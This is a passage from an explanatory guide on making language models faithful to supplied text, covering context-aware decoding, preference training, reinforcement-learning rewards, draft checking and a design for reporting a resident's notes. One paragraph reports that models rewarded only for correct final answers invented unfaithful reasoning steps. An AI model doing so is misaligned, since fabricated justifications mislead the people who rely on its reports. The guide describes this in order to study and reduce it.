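A developer who can see the model's scores for each possible next token can change them before the model picks one. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding, which runs the model twice at every step, once with the supplied text and once without it. It then exaggerates the difference that the text makes:

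$$\text{new score}=(1+a)\times\text{score with text}-a\times\text{score without text}$$

The number *a* sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the traffic study gives 6,000 vehicles a day, but the model has learned an outdated count of 4,000. With *a* = 0.5, the scores could change like this:

| Answer | With text | Without text | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 (the study) | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.75 |
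| 4,000 (learned) | 2.2 | 2.5 | 1.5 × 2.2 − 0.5 × 2.5 = 2.05 |

The study's number is now more likely than the outdated one, which had been slightly ahead. If these were the only two candidates, the probability of the study's number would rise from 45% to 67%.

Now suppose the model has learned the true count of 6,000, and the supplied leaflet misprints it as 9,000. If the scores are the same as before, the correction puts 9,000 ahead by the same margin. The formula boosts whatever the text made more likely, whether or not the text is right, so a convincing error can get as large a boost as a fact.

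Using *a* = 1 for passages with altered facts, Shi and colleagues raised the score of LLaMA-30B, a 2023 base model with no training as an assistant, from 9.6% to 37.7%. FLAN-T5 11B, which was trained to follow instructions, improved only from 73.0% to 77.1%. The current models that Jeripity Venkata tested usually accepted a false sentence without any help, so they probably have even less to gain.

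The correction can also reduce accuracy, because it applies equally to every token. Yu and colleagues found that it raised the rate at which Llama 3 8B followed altered passages from 70.2% to 81.6%. But across all their questions, including those asked without a passage, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 34.5% to 30.3%. Their own method, FIDES, which applies most of the correction to the words of the answer, raised the two figures to 88.2% and 43.4%.

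Running the model twice roughly doubles the computation, and FIDES adds another 8% to 11%. Companies that sell access to closed models generally don't give customers the full scores, so these methods are mainly useful with open models.

Jin and colleagues, who argue that the user's purpose should decide which source wins, built a version that can push in either direction:

$$p_{\text{final}}\propto p_{\text{prompt}}\times\left(\frac{p_{\text{text}}}{p_{\text{learned}}}\right)^{\lambda}$$

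A positive λ moves the answer towards the text, and a negative one moves it towards learned knowledge. The program initially sets trust in the text to 0.9 if the user asks for strict reliance on it, or 0.3 if the user wants the truth and warns that the text may mislead. It then adjusts for the model's confidence in each source, and makes almost no change where the two agree. A user who wanted the true count in the leaflet example could therefore get 6,000. But the method can't correct a misprint about a town whose traffic the model never learned, and it needs five sets of probabilities for every token.

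### Training the model to follow the text

Training can make a model prefer supplied text without a special prompt or extra computation later. Bi and colleagues did this with pairs of answers, one faithful to the passage and one "stubborn" answer from learned knowledge. In one example, they altered a passage to make the English footballer Bobby Moore American and to name Željko Komšić as the American president. When the question is who is head of state in Moore's country, the faithful answer is Komšić and the stubborn one is Charles III.

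They trained the models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

$$L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(\text{faithful})}{\pi_0(\text{faithful})}-\log\frac{\pi(\text{stubborn})}{\pi_0(\text{stubborn})}\right]\right)$$

Here π is the model's current probability of giving a particular answer, π₀ is that probability before training, σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its original behaviour. The loss falls when the faithful answer gains more probability than the stubborn one.

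Training on faithful answers contrasted with unfaithful ones raised the share of answers that followed the altered passage from 24.0% to 74.3% for Qwen2-7B and from 35.8% to 69.7% for Llama 3 8B. Attribution in the prompt hadn't helped Llama 3. Training it on the faithful answers alone raised its share only to 36.9%, so nearly all of its gain depended on the contrast.

*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* compares prompting, decoding and training on the same two models. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the altered text in two tests: ConFiQA, which Bi's team built, and FaithEval.

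| Method | ConFiQA, Llama 3.1 8B | ConFiQA, Qwen3-8B | FaithEval, Llama 3.1 8B | FaithEval, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage alone | 49.0 | 64.2 | 53.1 | 23.8 |
| Attribution and instruction in the prompt | 67.4 | 69.2 | 15.1 | 13.9 |
| Context-aware decoding | 38.1 | 62.0 | 42.7 | 28.7 |
| Context-DPO | 76.7 | 63.9 | 53.7 | 24.0 |
| CANOE (training, 2025) | 77.7 | 86.5 | 56.3 | 60.2 |
| The team's own training method | 91.7 | 94.3 | 64.4 | 61.6 |

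Among these methods, only CANOE and the team's own method scored higher than the plain passage in every column. Attribution helped on one test and did badly on the other, perhaps partly because exact-match scoring penalises answers that begin with "In the speaker's opinion". Context-aware decoding lowered three of the four scores, although Yu's team had found that it made models follow altered passages more often. Context-DPO left Qwen3-8B's scores almost unchanged, which may mean the training barely took effect on that model. Developers can't assume a published gain will carry over to another model or kind of question.

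More recent methods use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and is rewarded for the good ones. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), part of the reward comes from a model that judges whether the context supports an answer, "regardless of whether it seems factually correct". This made a small Qwen3 model more faithful on FaithEval without any labelled answers, but its average accuracy was slightly lower than with a reward for accuracy alone.

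Rewarding a model only for accuracy can make it less faithful. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) found this in small models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When only the final answer was rewarded, the models made more unfaithful claims in reasoning that ended correctly. A council's model might, for example, report the resident's vote correctly but invent a reason for it. Rewarding individual steps as well reduced the problem.

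The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training on inputs of more than 32,000 tokens, with a reward based on a judge that checks every claim in an answer. Such judges become less reliable as inputs get longer, so the developers added tasks built from structured data, for which a database program can compute the right answer. This works for totals and rankings, but a database query can't determine whether a summary has preserved the meaning of "only if".

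Training also affects everyone who later uses the model. A council that wants the model to question a leaflet can remove a strict instruction from its prompt, but it can't easily undo a habit the model learned in training.

### Checking the answer before anyone sees it

A program can test a finished draft and then repair it or hold it back. *VeriCite* (2025) divides this work between several prompts. The model first drafts an answer with a citation in every sentence. It then reads each passage separately, checks whether it helps answer the question, and extracts the evidence. This should make the model less likely to merge two residents' views, but with five passages, the relevance checks alone take five more requests.

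The benefit depends on how well the checker recognises errors. If a council had withheld every response that GPT-5 judged unfaithful in Cheng and colleagues' comparison with human ratings, the share of unfaithful responses would have fallen from 21% to 11%, but the council would also have lost 115 of the 320 responses, most of them faithful. Better checkers should therefore be worth the effort, and Filice and colleagues show that improving predictions of faithfulness also improves the applications that rely on them.

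Since so many of the rejected drafts are sound, repairing them or sending them to a person makes more sense than discarding them. But repairs can introduce errors. For example, a draft might read "The resident would vote for the bypass, but only if the allotments stay on their present site", and the checker might reject the second half because the note doesn't mention a site. Deleting that half would remove the uncertain detail but make the resident's support seem unconditional. Replacing it with the resident's exact words is safer. If the model rewrites the sentence instead, the program should check the new version.

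Checking whether the source supports each claim misses omissions. A second check can start from the cited passages, listing their conditions, hedges and dates and looking for each one in the draft.

### A design for one person's notes

These remedies can work together. Suppose the resident lets the council consult a folder of personal notes, and an employee asks, "Would this resident vote for the bypass?" The folder contains the original note, dated March, and a later one:

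> June. I have read the traffic study now. I still want the allotments left alone.

The program stores each short note whole, with its author and date, so a search can't return a claim without its condition. It searches by meaning and by keyword, then adds the newest notes on the subject in case the resident has changed their mind. It doesn't add a profile summary, because Yoon and colleagues found that adding one made predictions based on a person's own reviews less accurate.

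**Writing the answer.** The system prompt could be as short as this:

> Report the resident's position from the notes. First list the notes that bear on the question, including any that limit or contradict the others. If there are none, write "The notes do not cover this." Keep every condition. Cite a note for any point that people might dispute. Write in short, plain sentences, as the resident does.

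Only the last sentence is a persona instruction, and it sets the tone without describing the resident. The model therefore isn't given a "typical resident" whose opinions it could use to fill gaps. Keeping the persona to one line may also make the model less likely to neglect its other instructions, which models given expert roles did in Ji and colleagues' tests.

**Quoting and checking.** Suppose the first draft is "The resident supports the bypass and has read the traffic study." The program confirms that the cited notes exist and inserts their full text. A check of individual claims might pass this draft, but the check for missing conditions finds no mention of the allotments and returns it. The second draft reads:

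> The resident would vote for the bypass only if the allotments stay. The resident had not read the traffic study in March, but had read it by June and still wanted the allotments left alone.

The employee sees this with both notes underneath. If the next question is about a cycle lane, the answer is that the notes do not cover it. If the council still wants a prediction, the program should request it separately, label it as the model's guess, and show no quotation beside it that might make the guess seem backed by the resident.

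**Asking the author.** The resident then reviews anything that will go to the planning committee. MIT Jameel Clinic's *Making it easier to verify an AI model’s responses* describes checking answers against long documents as onerous and error-prone, so each claim should appear next to the note it came from. Specific questions such as "Is a condition missing?" and "Do you still think this?" are better than asking whether the resident is happy with the text, because people can be happy with writing that no longer expresses their view. If the resident isn't available, an employee should read the original notes in full.

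Researchers have mostly tested these parts separately and on factual questions. Before relying on the whole system, the council should try it on questions that the resident has already answered, including some that the notes don't cover.

When the resident corrects an answer, the program should save the correction as a new dated note in the resident's own words. If it only edited the model's summary, the next search would find the old notes, and the model could repeat the mistake.
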